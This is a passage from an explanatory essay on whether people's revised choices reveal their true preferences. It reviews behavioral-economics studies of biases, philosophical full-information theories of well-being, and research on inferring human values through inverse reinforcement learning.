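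A person who refuses a commitment device may still have present bias. *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (2019), an earlier version of the study, shows that people with present bias will seldom want such a device if they are uncertain about the future. A contract to visit the gym three times a week is a bad deal for someone who might catch the flu, even if her willpower is weak.

Allcott and colleagues argue that the criticism applies less to their phone limits. Their participants set limits repeatedly and lived with them for 12 weeks, whereas the gym contracts asked for a single decision about something unfamiliar. People who used the limits more were also more likely to say that they wanted to cut down and to report symptoms of addiction, a connection missing at the gym. A different method gave an even larger estimate of the problem. The researchers asked people to choose between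 the bonus for reduced use and various fixed payments, and 24 percent said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted the incentive. Sustained use of a limit, backed by what the person says about her habits, is therefore fairly good evidence that she regards her behavior as a lapse, while signing a single contract is poor evidence.

### Seeing an error and letting it stand

In a common theory of judgment, a fast process supplies intuitions and a slow one checks them, and people keep a faulty intuition because the slow process never caught it. Risen (2016), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, argues that this theory wrongly treats detecting an error and correcting it as a single step. People can detect an error and still not correct it, which Risen calls acquiescence. Her main example is superstition. In *Believing What You Don't Believe*, a *New York Times* article, Risen and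 Nussbaum (2015) describe people who recognize that a superstitious belief is impossible but still act on it.

People who know the odds can also show the ratio bias, which is preferring a larger number of winners to a better chance of winning. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl had 1 red bean out of 10, and the other had a smaller proportion, such as 7 out of 100. Many people chose the bowl with 100 beans. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans to draw.

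*The Ratio Bias Phenomenon* (Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval, 2009) cites the original experiments, in which 61 percent of people in one and 54 percent in the other chose a bowl with 9 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. When the larger bowl had only 5 red beans in 100, which gave half the chance of winning, 23 and 34 percent still chose it. Choosing 9 in 100 over 1 in 10 costs an average of only one cent a draw when the prize is a dollar.

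The early experiments also counted every choice of the worse bowl as ratio bias, although some people choose badly through inattention. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) therefore included rounds in which the larger container had the better odds. Over 300 rounds, students chose wrongly 41 percent of the time when the small container had the better odds and about 25 percent of the time when the large one did. The 16-point gap is evidence of a real bias, but most of the wrong choices could have been ordinary error. Small payments for success made people more accurate overall without reducing the bias.

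Lefebvre and colleagues suspected that the ratio bias depended on experimenters watching people choose and, in some studies, telling them to follow their gut. They first ran an anonymous version with 166 students in Rotterdam, and only 23 percent chose a 9 in 100 chance over a 1 in 10 chance. In Lyon they then had 78 students make 25 choices in random order, with one choice paid for real. The students picked the large urn in 7 percent of the cases where it was worse and the small urn in 10 percent of the cases where it was worse, so their errors did not favor the large urn.

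The evidence that money removed the bias is weak. Real prizes made no significant difference in Rotterdam, where any one choice had a tiny chance of counting, and multiplying the prizes by ten made none in Lyon. Anonymity, random order and the lack of any picture of the urns may have mattered as much as money.

#### Envelopes, blackjack and football

To demonstrate acquiescence, an experimenter must show that a person has a faulty intuition, recognizes that it is wrong, and follows it anyway, to their own disadvantage. Walco and Risen (2016), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, asked people separately for their gut preference, the rational choice, and the choice they wanted to make. They began with a version of the ratio bias, in which people could draw from a tray with 10 red marbles in 100 or a tray with 1 in 9. Among those who correctly named the second tray as the rational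 choice, the pull of the larger number of red marbles was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Their next experiment worked better. One of three envelopes held $5. People in the main group guessed which one, wrote their name on it, and could then exchange it for the other two. Exchanging raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, so refusing costs about $1.67 on average. People in a control group chose between one envelope picked at random and the other two. Of the 150 participants, 118 correctly said that two envelopes were more likely to win. Even among those 118, people who had written their name on an envelope were significantly more likely than those in the control group to choose one envelope over two.

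In the blackjack experiment, players held 13 against a dealer showing 4. The best play is to stand (take no more cards), but most people feel they should take another. Walco and Risen compared this hand with one in which standing had the same advantage and also felt right. People who knew that standing was the better play took a card more often when taking one felt right.

The published version (2017) added a football decision, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*. A team protecting a late lead could kick the ball away or try to keep it, and participants saw figures showing that trying to keep it gave the better chance of winning. Of the 205 people who faced this problem, 81 felt that kicking was best but recognized that trying to keep the ball was more likely to win. More than half of the 81 chose to kick anyway,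 which is at least one in five of all 205. Across the four experiments, between 30 and just over 50 percent of people with a faulty intuition followed it knowingly.

It is harder to say whether they made a mistake. A person who gives up her envelope and then sees $5 come out of it will feel worse than if she had never owned it. She may keep it to avoid that feeling and consider $1.67 a fair price for doing so. Some people in Bonn may have chosen lotteries to avoid regret too. Walco and Risen established that she knew the odds, but they didn't ask whether winning was all she cared about. Regret is a less likely explanation in blackjack, where taking a card can lose the hand immediately.

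People may also tell themselves that the rule doesn't apply this time. Walco suggests that acquiescence is more likely when a person can set aside what she knows is generally true and find something special about the case. Someone who keeps both an axiom and the choice that violates it could be doing this, and may be unsure herself whether she is making a considered exception.

Other researchers have since found the pattern in different tasks. In *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition*, Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi (2021) ran four studies in which people were asked for a first answer, then the rational answer, then a final one. The problems involved ratios and base rates (how common something is in a population). In every study, some people identified the rational answer and then went back to their first answer. How often they did this depended on the task and on how reflective they were.

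### Where each bias stands

For each bias, the table shows what people think of it and what they do once they know about it. The last column rates the evidence for those two answers, which for most of the biases is much weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. "No good study" means that researchers have not yet directly asked enough people the question.

| Bias | Do people call it an error? | Do they correct it when told? | Strength of the evidence |
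|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in a circle | Usually | Often: 66% of conflicts at Ohio State | Fairly strong |
| Switching because of an irrelevant third option | Usually | 78% of conflicts in the laboratory, but 21% of violations online | Fairly strong that some do; the rate is uncertain |
| Allais pattern | Opinion is divided | Under half, after reading Savage's argument | Fairly strong that many keep it |
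| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | No good study | Mostly not, in a group of 29 | Weak |
| "Saved" or "die" wording | Usually, among 31 students | No good study; a prompt to reflect did not help | Weak on what people think; strong that expertise is no cure |
| Order of moral cases | No good study | No good study; a prompt to reflect did not help | Strong only that the bias persists |
| Anchoring | No good study, though warned students tried to avoid it | Partly | Fairly strong |
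| Counting sunk costs | Divided: 73% of 31 students defended it in one case | No good study of a brief explanation; a semester's class changed most students | Weak |
| Keeping a default | No good study | Rarely, after disclosure | Moderate, but people may keep a default because they approve of it |
| Using a phone too much | Over half of the volunteers | Knowing is not enough; optional limits cut use by 16% | Strong for volunteers |
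| Preferring more winning beans at worse odds | Many who do it say the odds are worse | Often not in 1994; no bias to correct in Lyon | Disputed |
| Following a hunch against known odds | They call it irrational, though perhaps not a mistake | 30% to just over 50% of those with the hunch do not | Moderate; the stakes were small |

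## Does a revised choice show what the person wanted all along?

A person who changes a choice after seeing that it broke a rule she accepts seems to have found out what she wanted. Her aims stayed the same, but she knew more about how to achieve them the second time, so the second choice is better evidence of those aims. We reason this way about ordinary corrections. If someone picks an electricity tariff, sees the yearly totals side by side and moves to the cheapest, we assume that she wanted to save money all along. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the general argument but accept it for cases like this one, because the suppliers sell the same product and people would rather pay less for it.

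Benjamin and colleagues, who asked Cornell students to reconsider their retirement investments, state the argument's assumptions. They assume that a person's welfare depends on what she would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of thinking. Nobody reaches that state in a laboratory, so they also assume that preferences formed closer to it are a better guide to her welfare than those formed further away.

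That assumption can fail when a person makes several errors at once. Suppose an investor overestimates both the risk of shares and their average return. The errors cancel, and he buys about the right amount. If an adviser corrects only his view of the risk, he will buy too much. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that their students reconsidered several times, with no sign that choices moved one way and then back within a session. This is some reassurance, but the students would still have kept any error that none of the prompts addressed.

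Not everyone who revises a choice has learned more about the options. People who looked longer at the gasoline offers learned which one was cheaper. But people see all the prizes and chances in the Allais problem from the start, so someone who revises a choice there has instead noticed how it relates to another choice she made.

Whether the person's aims stayed the same is the hardest thing to check. She may have found a better way to get what she wanted, or she may have come to want something else, and the revision looks the same either way. In more than a third of the revised pairs at Cornell, students said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted.

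### Other reasons to revise

A student may change an answer because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Benjamin and colleagues call this the central limitation of every method that shows people how their choices break rules. They tried to reduce this pressure by always letting students keep both answers or switch both. A student may also dislike looking inconsistent, even to herself, and give up whichever answer she minds losing less. If she is tired, she may click whatever seems likely to end the questions.

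She may also have had no preference until somebody asked. In what psychologists call preference construction, a person works out what she wants while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Infante and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, who gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. This difference is hard to explain if most students had arrived with a price in mind.

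Placebo prompts about answers that already agree can test some of these explanations, and a second session can test others.

| Why she might have revised | What placebo prompts can show | What a second session can show |
|---|---|---|
| She switches whenever someone invites her to | They can rule this out | Little more |
| She wants to please the experimenter | They can't rule this out | Her old answers may return, which would suggest it |
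| She dislikes looking inconsistent | They can't rule this out | Her old answers may return, which would suggest it |
| She is tired and clicks at random | They can largely rule this out | Whether she revises the same way when rested |
| She formed the preference while answering | They can't rule this out | It can't rule this out |

The Cornell students left almost all of their placebo pairs unchanged, so an open invitation to switch explains very little of the revision in the other pairs. But the placebo pairs contained no embarrassing inconsistency and no hint of disapproval, so students who wanted to please or to look consistent would also have left them unchanged.

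A student who revised her answers only to go along with the experimenter might return to her old ones weeks later. Agreement between the Cornell sessions rose only slightly after revision, which suggests that many revisions didn't last. Even if a revision lasts, the person may have constructed the preference while revising. Someone who first decides in March that she wants a cautious pension may remember her reasons in April and decide the same way, just as she would if she had always wanted one.

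A prompt may also push people in a particular direction. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, describes a household that can afford either a newer car or a larger gift to charity. A prompt to think about the moral side may lead the household to give more, or may change nothing, but it shouldn't move anyone from the gift to the car. A household that gives more has put more weight on something it already cared about, without learning a new fact or correcting an error. If the prompts grow stronger, its choices move steadily in one direction, and it never returns to an option it has abandoned. Ertemel offers a mathematical model and no data, but the model makes orderly change within a session less reassuring than Benjamin and colleagues take it to be, because steady emphasis on one consideration would also produce it.

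### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioral economists think that people have consistent preferences underneath their biased choices, and would reveal them if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. These economists try to recover those preferences by removing the effects of error from people's choices. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

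Critics of preference purification object that it treats a human being as a perfectly consistent agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. No economist believes people are really like this, but purification works only if people can reason their way to one consistent ranking whatever the context. Its advocates don't describe this reasoning, and it isn't needed to explain behavior. Psychologists can explain why cake sells better at the front of a cafeteria counter by showing that people give more attention to what is in front of them, and labeling one pattern of attention "correct" would add nothing to that explanation.

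A person without any of these limitations might still have inconsistent preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and exactly what it would do to his health, but these facts may not determine whether the enjoyment or his health matters more to him. He feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front, and if he has no reason to prefer either food, following that pull is not a mistake.

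If a truly rational person has to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference to fill the gap. Infante and colleagues see little sense in calling that invention Joe's hidden preference.

They find a similar fault in a statistical method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers about risk. The doctor first fits a model in which people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. She then replaces those weights with the true probabilities and follows the corrected model.

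This correction treats people who show the Allais pattern as if they had misjudged the odds. The model can explain the pattern because it gives more weight to the step from a 99 percent chance to certainty than to the step from 10 to 11 percent. But people have just read the odds, and anyone told that an outcome has a 1 percent chance would, if asked, say 1 percent. The model describes their choices well without showing that they believed anything false. Infante and colleagues accept the doctor's use of the correction, because she needs some way to decide, and object only to the claim that it reveals what the patient really wanted.

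In a 2016 reply, Hausman agreed that there is no inner agent but denied that purification needs one. His example is a man who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. From these ordinary facts we can conclude that fruit fits what matters most to him, and he can confirm or dispute that. Hausman also regards preferences as evidence about a person's welfare, and denies that welfare consists in satisfying them. On this view, an economist can learn from the man's regret without working out a complete ranking of everything he might eat. Benjamin and colleagues cite Hausman to defend their own method, and treat a hidden preference as useful to attribute to someone even if it doesn't literally exist.

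In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by supposing that Joe values his health and looks, but also small pleasures and some spontaneity. When he looks in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he would have regretted missing the cake. He weighs the same things in both places but strikes a different balance. Asking him which judgment reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

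Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that nobody knows which presentation is unbiased. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one but put a higher price on the other, even though choosing and pricing both seem fair ways to find out what someone prefers.

The dispute is partly about how consistent the regrets of a typical person in Joe's position are. If he regrets choosing cake when he is at the mirror, at his desk and in the queue, and never regrets choosing fruit, then he makes the same judgment in all of these settings, and Hausman can cite that judgment without assuming an inner agent. The volunteers who set limits on their phone use and kept them for weeks look something like this. If he sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes the fruit, he may have no stable preference to find. Infante and colleagues have shown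 that economists can't assume a hidden consistent preference, but not how often people have one.

### How Savage dropped a preference

Dietrich and colleagues use Savage's unusually detailed account of his own revision to examine a doubt that the philosopher John Broome had raised. A person may believe that rationality requires her preferences to be consistent and still be unable to reason her way to consistent preferences. Her belief is about rationality, so it doesn't make her want one gamble more than another, and it can't remove an unwelcome preference.

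Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct what Savage did in four steps:

1. He starts with his first reactions, including a preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
2. He looks at the ticket table. For tickets 1 to 11 he finds that he would rather have Gamble 3, and for the others he doesn't care which gamble he holds.
3. He puts these together. Gamble 3 is better in one case and just as good in the other, and either case could occur, so he prefers Gamble 3.
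4. He now has two opposite preferences about the same pair. When he notices this, the older one disappears.

Only the third step is reasoning in Broome's sense, in which a person draws a new attitude from those she already has. Reasoning of that kind can't delete an attitude. Some automatic process removed Savage's old preference, and he only observed that it had gone. Similarly, he wrote elsewhere in his book that when he looked at three circular preferences side by side, he found that at least one was no longer a preference. A person can become more consistent this way. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's method escapes Broome's objection, because he thought about the gambles themselves and never argued from what rationality requires.

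Savage's revised choice doesn't show that he had preferred Gamble 3 all along. Economists who purify preferences look for errors that almost anyone would recognize, such as a misread number or a lapse of self-control. Allais had stated every prize and probability plainly, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them or acted against his own judgment at lunch. He did fail to think about tickets 1 to 11 by themselves. But if he had, he would only have had the two conflicting preferences earlier in the day, and he would still have needed to give one up.

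According to Dietrich and colleagues, Savage settled the matter by approving of one way of looking at the problem. The original wording leads people to compare a 90 percent chance of getting nothing with an 89 percent chance, which feels like no difference. The ticket table leads them to compare one losing ticket with none. Savage trusted the table, which is unsurprising because his theory describes every decision in that form. Someone without that attachment might follow all four steps and find that the newer preference had disappeared. Or she might lose the older preference and feel it return as soon as she reread the original question.

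### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have long debated a more ambitious version of the argument for trusting revisions, based on the view that a person's good is whatever she would want if she knew everything relevant. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) shows why her actual wants can't define her good. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple may not want it because he has never tasted it. Yet philosophers in this tradition don't want an outside judge to decide what is good for a person. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the thought behind such theories is that the goals by which we measure the success of someone's life must not be completely alien to her own.

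Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, at the right moments, and her desires are rational if they survive. For example, a man who has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four might keep reminding himself how rarely dogs bite. If the aversion fades, it was not rational in Brandt's sense.

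In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, rather than what the informed version would want for herself. The two can differ because a fully informed person has no use for a guidebook, but her ignorant counterpart may need one badly. Railton described a dehydrated traveler who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. A version of him who knew this would want him to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him, whatever he craves. Philosophers call the informed version an ideal adviser.

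J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can be presented vividly in many ways. A person can learn about a famine from a table of figures, a photograph or a survivor's story, and each may move her differently. So there is no single set of desires that she would have given "all the facts, vividly presented." In the disease problem, too, someone can know that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die, and still lean one way or the other depending on which number she has in mind.

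Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. He argues that a person may have to live a life to know what it is like. If the adviser tries out different lives in turn, each one changes how the next will feel. Someone who has already lived in a big city, for example, can't find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know nothing else. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end, it will have many verdicts from many points of view and no obvious way to choose among them. It might even see an ordinary human life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and advise accordingly.

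In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati asked why the adviser's wishes should count for the person at all. To appreciate every possible life, the adviser would need capacities and character traits that the person lacks, and with those it would no longer clearly be the same person. If it kept her own traits instead, it couldn't appreciate some lives, so it wouldn't be fully informed.

Defenders can reply that most decisions need far less information than this. The traveler's adviser has to know about milk and dehydration, but not about monastic life. This reply works well when a few facts settle the matter, as they do with electricity tariffs, but much less well when someone is choosing a career. Railton's wording also answers part of Rosati's objection, since his adviser has to consider the actual person's situation and needn't recommend what the adviser would enjoy. But it doesn't specify the order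 in which the adviser should learn things.

As a repair, Rosati suggested that the adviser should form its view under conditions that the actual person, thinking about them in an ordinary calm moment, would accept as giving the advice authority. This resembles Savage's approval of the ticket table and has the same problem, which is that another person might approve of something else.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the adviser can't sensibly want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and that whether it would be irrational depends on how she could come to have it. Suppose the adviser knows that she would be happiest as a beekeeper but can't tell her this in a way she would have any reason to believe. If she developed the desire anyway, it would be a whim. On Shemmer's account, what the adviser can reasonably want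 for her is limited by what it can reliably tell her. This limit brings the theory closer to what happens when an experimenter explains an axiom to someone.

### Two ways out of the same conflict

Suppose a woman chooses Gambles 1 and 4, accepts the sure-thing principle, and uses the ticket table to resolve the conflict. She begins with tickets 1 to 11, as Savage did, and finds that she would keep the sure $500,000. She therefore stays with Gamble 1 and switches from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

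Suppose instead that she begins with Situation 2. She will probably win nothing with either gamble. An 11 percent chance feels almost the same to her as a 10 percent chance, and the larger prize is five times the smaller, so she is sure she prefers Gamble 4. Then she looks at the table and sees that Situation 1 differs only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, which she agrees shouldn't matter. She decides that she had been valuing certainty for its own sake, and switches from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

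She uses the same principle both times and makes no mistake. She uses the judgment she is more confident in to settle the other one, and her starting point determines which judgment that is. Suppose also that, whichever choice she made, she remembers her reasons a month later and chooses the same way again.

Both results fit expected utility theory. On a utility scale where winning nothing is worth 0 to her and winning $2,500,000 is worth 100, she should choose Gambles 1 and 3 if $500,000 is worth more than about 90.9, and Gambles 2 and 4 if it is worth less. Both pairs also pass Gilboa's test, because she has heard the analysis and is content with her choices, so neither the theory nor the test gives a reason to prefer one pair over the other.

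An economist who believes in hidden preferences must conclude that one of these results is wrong, because on that view the person choosing already had a value for $500,000 before she sat down, and it was either above or below 90.9. But the economist can't identify a failure of attention, information, ability or self-control that occurred on one route and not the other. Benjamin and colleagues could ask her to reconsider again after showing her both lines of thought. Their assumption that more deliberation brings people closer to their real preferences would be more plausible if she then settled on the same pair from either starting point, and less plausible if she kept defending whichever pair she had reached first.

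Hausman would want to know more about her. If she has debts and often lies awake worrying about money, the sure $500,000 probably fits what matters to her, and he could say the second route led her to a mistake. If nothing else in her life favors either answer, he needn't insist that one is right, since he accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. Replacing her choices with the nearest consistent set wouldn't settle the question either, because each route changes exactly one of her choices.

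The woman already knows every fact about the gambles, so an ideal adviser would be in the same position. It would have to think about them in some order. If it considered both orders and still had no view, a defender of Railton could conclude that the two pairs would be equally good for her. The result of Brandt's test might depend on which comparison she rehearsed most.

Dietrich and colleagues consider both routes legitimate ways to reason, and her final preferences depend on which way of looking at the problem she approves of. Infante and colleagues would add that she didn't already have either pair of preferences beneath the surface, and that her original choice of Gambles 1 and 4 may not have been an error. Someone who met her only afterward would see a consistent person with a definite attitude to risk, and no sign that she could as easily have ended up with the other one.

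## Can a learner separate bias from preference by watching behaviour?

A value learner is often like someone who met that woman only after she had made up her mind. The standard method for inferring her values from her choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a system learns to act in ways that score highly on it. The inverse method starts from someone's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists call a similar idea revealed preference.

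Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers use the method both to copy people's behaviour and to learn their motives. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver doesn't need the driver's real motives as long as the copying works, but an assistant that will make decisions for the driver does, because it will act in situations where it has no behaviour to copy.

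Either way, the learner needs a human model. The simplest one is that people always take the best available action, but then a single slip is impossible to explain. Most learners instead use a noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. For two options, A and B, the formula is:

P(A) = e^(α × V(A)) / (e^(α × V(A)) + e^(α × V(B)))

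V is the value of an option to the person, e is about 2.718, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (With more options, the denominator has more terms.) Suppose an hour of videos is worth one unit more to a woman than going to bed on time. She watches on 50 percent of nights if α is 0, 73 percent if α is 1, and 95 percent if α is 3.

A learner runs this calculation backward. Suppose it takes α to be 1 and starts with even odds that the videos are worth one unit more or one unit less to her than going to bed. Each night she watches multiplies the odds that they are worth more by about 2.7, and each night she goes to bed early divides them by the same amount. If she watches on seven nights out of ten, the odds reach about 55 to 1, so the learner assigns a 98 percent probability to her preferring the videos.

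But she may have present bias, and night after night break her plan to go to bed early. The noisy-choice model treats lapses as random, so they should cancel out over time, but hers all go the same way. If her plans are the better guide to what she wants, watching her for another month will only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion that she prefers to stay up late.

### Milder kinds of ambiguity

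Even with a correct human model, a learner that sees only choices can't separate the size of a value difference from α. A woman who watches on 73 percent of nights could have a value difference of 1 and an α of 1, or a difference of 2 and an α of 0.5. This rarely matters, because she ranks the options the same way in both cases.

When people make a series of choices, a learner can also assign rewards to the wrong moments. If a traveler gets a bonus for arriving in a town and a matching charge for leaving it, adjusted for the delay between them, the best route stays the same, so a learner can't tell from the traveler's behavior whether the bonus exists. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a learner that knows the noisy-choice model is right can infer the reward function from behavior only up to such shifts. These shifts are harmless as long as the learner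 has the right discount rate and knows how actions lead to outcomes. Seeing the same person in several environments can narrow the possibilities.

Separating bias from preference is harder when the learner also doesn't know what the person believes or how much she discounts the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that different combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting can produce the same choices. Researchers can sometimes get around this by assuming they know one of the three. For example, a tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can treat the reward as known and estimate the player's beliefs. It is harder to assume how much someone values an evening of watching videos.

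### Any reward function fits some human model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer if it made no assumptions about how rational people are. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Researchers call this complete description a policy.
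2. The learner tries to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner is a human model that turns any reward function into behavior, biases included.
3. A split is compatible with the evidence if the planner, given that reward function, produces the person's policy.
4. Take any reward function at all. One possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the person's policy. That pair is compatible, so behavior can't rule the reward function out.

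More observation won't help, because the learner knew the whole policy from the start. Including what the person says doesn't help by itself either. "I wish I had gone to bed" is one more piece of behavior, and a learner can treat it as a sign of regret only if it assumes something about how people's statements relate to what they want.

The next table gives four explanations of the woman's evenings. All of them predict everything she does equally well.

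| What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| To go to bed on time | She gives in to temptation | Help her stop watching |
| Whatever she actually does: it is worth 1, and anything else 0 | She is a perfect maximizer | Leave her alone |
| Anything except what she does: that is worth −1, and anything else 0 | She is a perfect minimizer | Prevent whatever she is about to do |
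| Nothing: every outcome is worth 0 | She is indifferent and just follows a fixed pattern | Anything it likes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. They are absurd descriptions of a person, but the behavior doesn't show this. An assistant that chooses wrongly can fall far short of the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Since behavior excludes no reward function, the assistant can't rule that one out.

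### Why simplicity doesn't remove the absurd explanations

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether absurd explanations are also more complicated, using the most general measure of simplicity they knew. This measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

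Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this limit because each consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 point for doing what the policy does".

A sensible explanation has to contain much more than a degenerate pair does. To account for anchoring, for example, it has to specify that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, how strong the effect is for this person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details make the program longer, so a learner that favours short programs will tend to select the degenerate pairs.

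Simplicity can't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite either. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner, the two cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. The woman now wants to be exhausted and is bad at achieving it, instead of wanting to get to bed and being bad at that. This explanation is only a few characters longer than the original, but it would lead an assistant to work against her.

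The proof about degenerate pairs covers programming languages that can express the steps briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code, but they would first have to know which explanation is sensible. The claim that sensible explanations are substantially longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much people disagree about what counts as irrational. Their examples include the disagreement among Slovic and Tversky's participants over the Allais problem. If people's judgments of rationality depend on their culture, their personality and what they last read, a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behavior it explains.

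The theorem is compatible with people having preferences that others can discover. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. The theorem also leaves open how much a learner has to assume. The answer could be anywhere in the wide range between simplicity alone, which is too little, and the noisy-choice model, which is too much.

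### Assuming particular biases

One response is to tell the learner which biases to expect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a learner that allows for people holding false beliefs and abandoning their plans.

For the second of these, they used hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and d is measured in days. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, she compares 3.23 with 3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110, but once the 30 days have passed she switches to the $100.

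Evans and colleagues applied this to walks around a small simulated town. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same chain. The learner infers either that her choices are extremely noisy or that she is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to walk past them. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store. She may be "sophisticated", meaning she expects to be tempted and plans around it.

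If the learner isn't told what Beth believes, it also has to consider that she may have been heading to the noodle shop on her route, not knowing it was closed. The learner can't decide between these explanations from one walk, so it assigns some probability to each.

In another test, a person walked to the donut store twice and to the café once. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts. The learner built by Evans and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café.

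Those two percentages are weaker evidence together than they look, because one measures the learner's confidence and the other a share of people. That share, 54 percent, is only 27 of 50 people, a result that could easily come from an evenly divided population. The free-form explanations are better evidence. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain either Alice's walk or Beth's in their own words. For each walk, the three kinds of explanation that people gave most often were also the three that the learner rated highest. This suggests that the learner's normative assumptions overlap with people's. It can't show that those assumptions are correct, because Alice and Beth were drawings on a grid and had no real preferences to check.

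*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends this approach by assuming that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, which leaves some things out. The method estimates which habits of attention make their behaviour most probable, so it can only find biases of the kind it assumes.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that accounts only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

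### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to have the learner infer the biases itself. They represented the planner with a neural network and trained it on 8,000 demonstrations in simulated mazes, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of demonstrator, one planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of the first six.

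Because of the impossibility result, the method still needed assumptions. Both versions assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. One version also learned from tasks in which it was told the rewards. The other assumed that demonstrators are close to rational and started with a network trained to plan perfectly.

Shah and colleagues scored each learner by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the reward function the learner inferred. They also tested how often the learner predicted the demonstrator's next move in a new maze. The table shows their figures, averaged over the twelve demonstrators.

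| How the learner got its human model | Moves predicted | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 59% | 67% |
| Assumed noisy choice | 59% | 80% |
| Learned it, with some rewards known | 60% | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from perfect planning | 61% | 86% |
| Learned it, starting from random settings | 69% | 3% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the assumption that people are roughly rational, the learner predicted behavior best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, so an engineer who compared learners only on their predictions would have chosen it.

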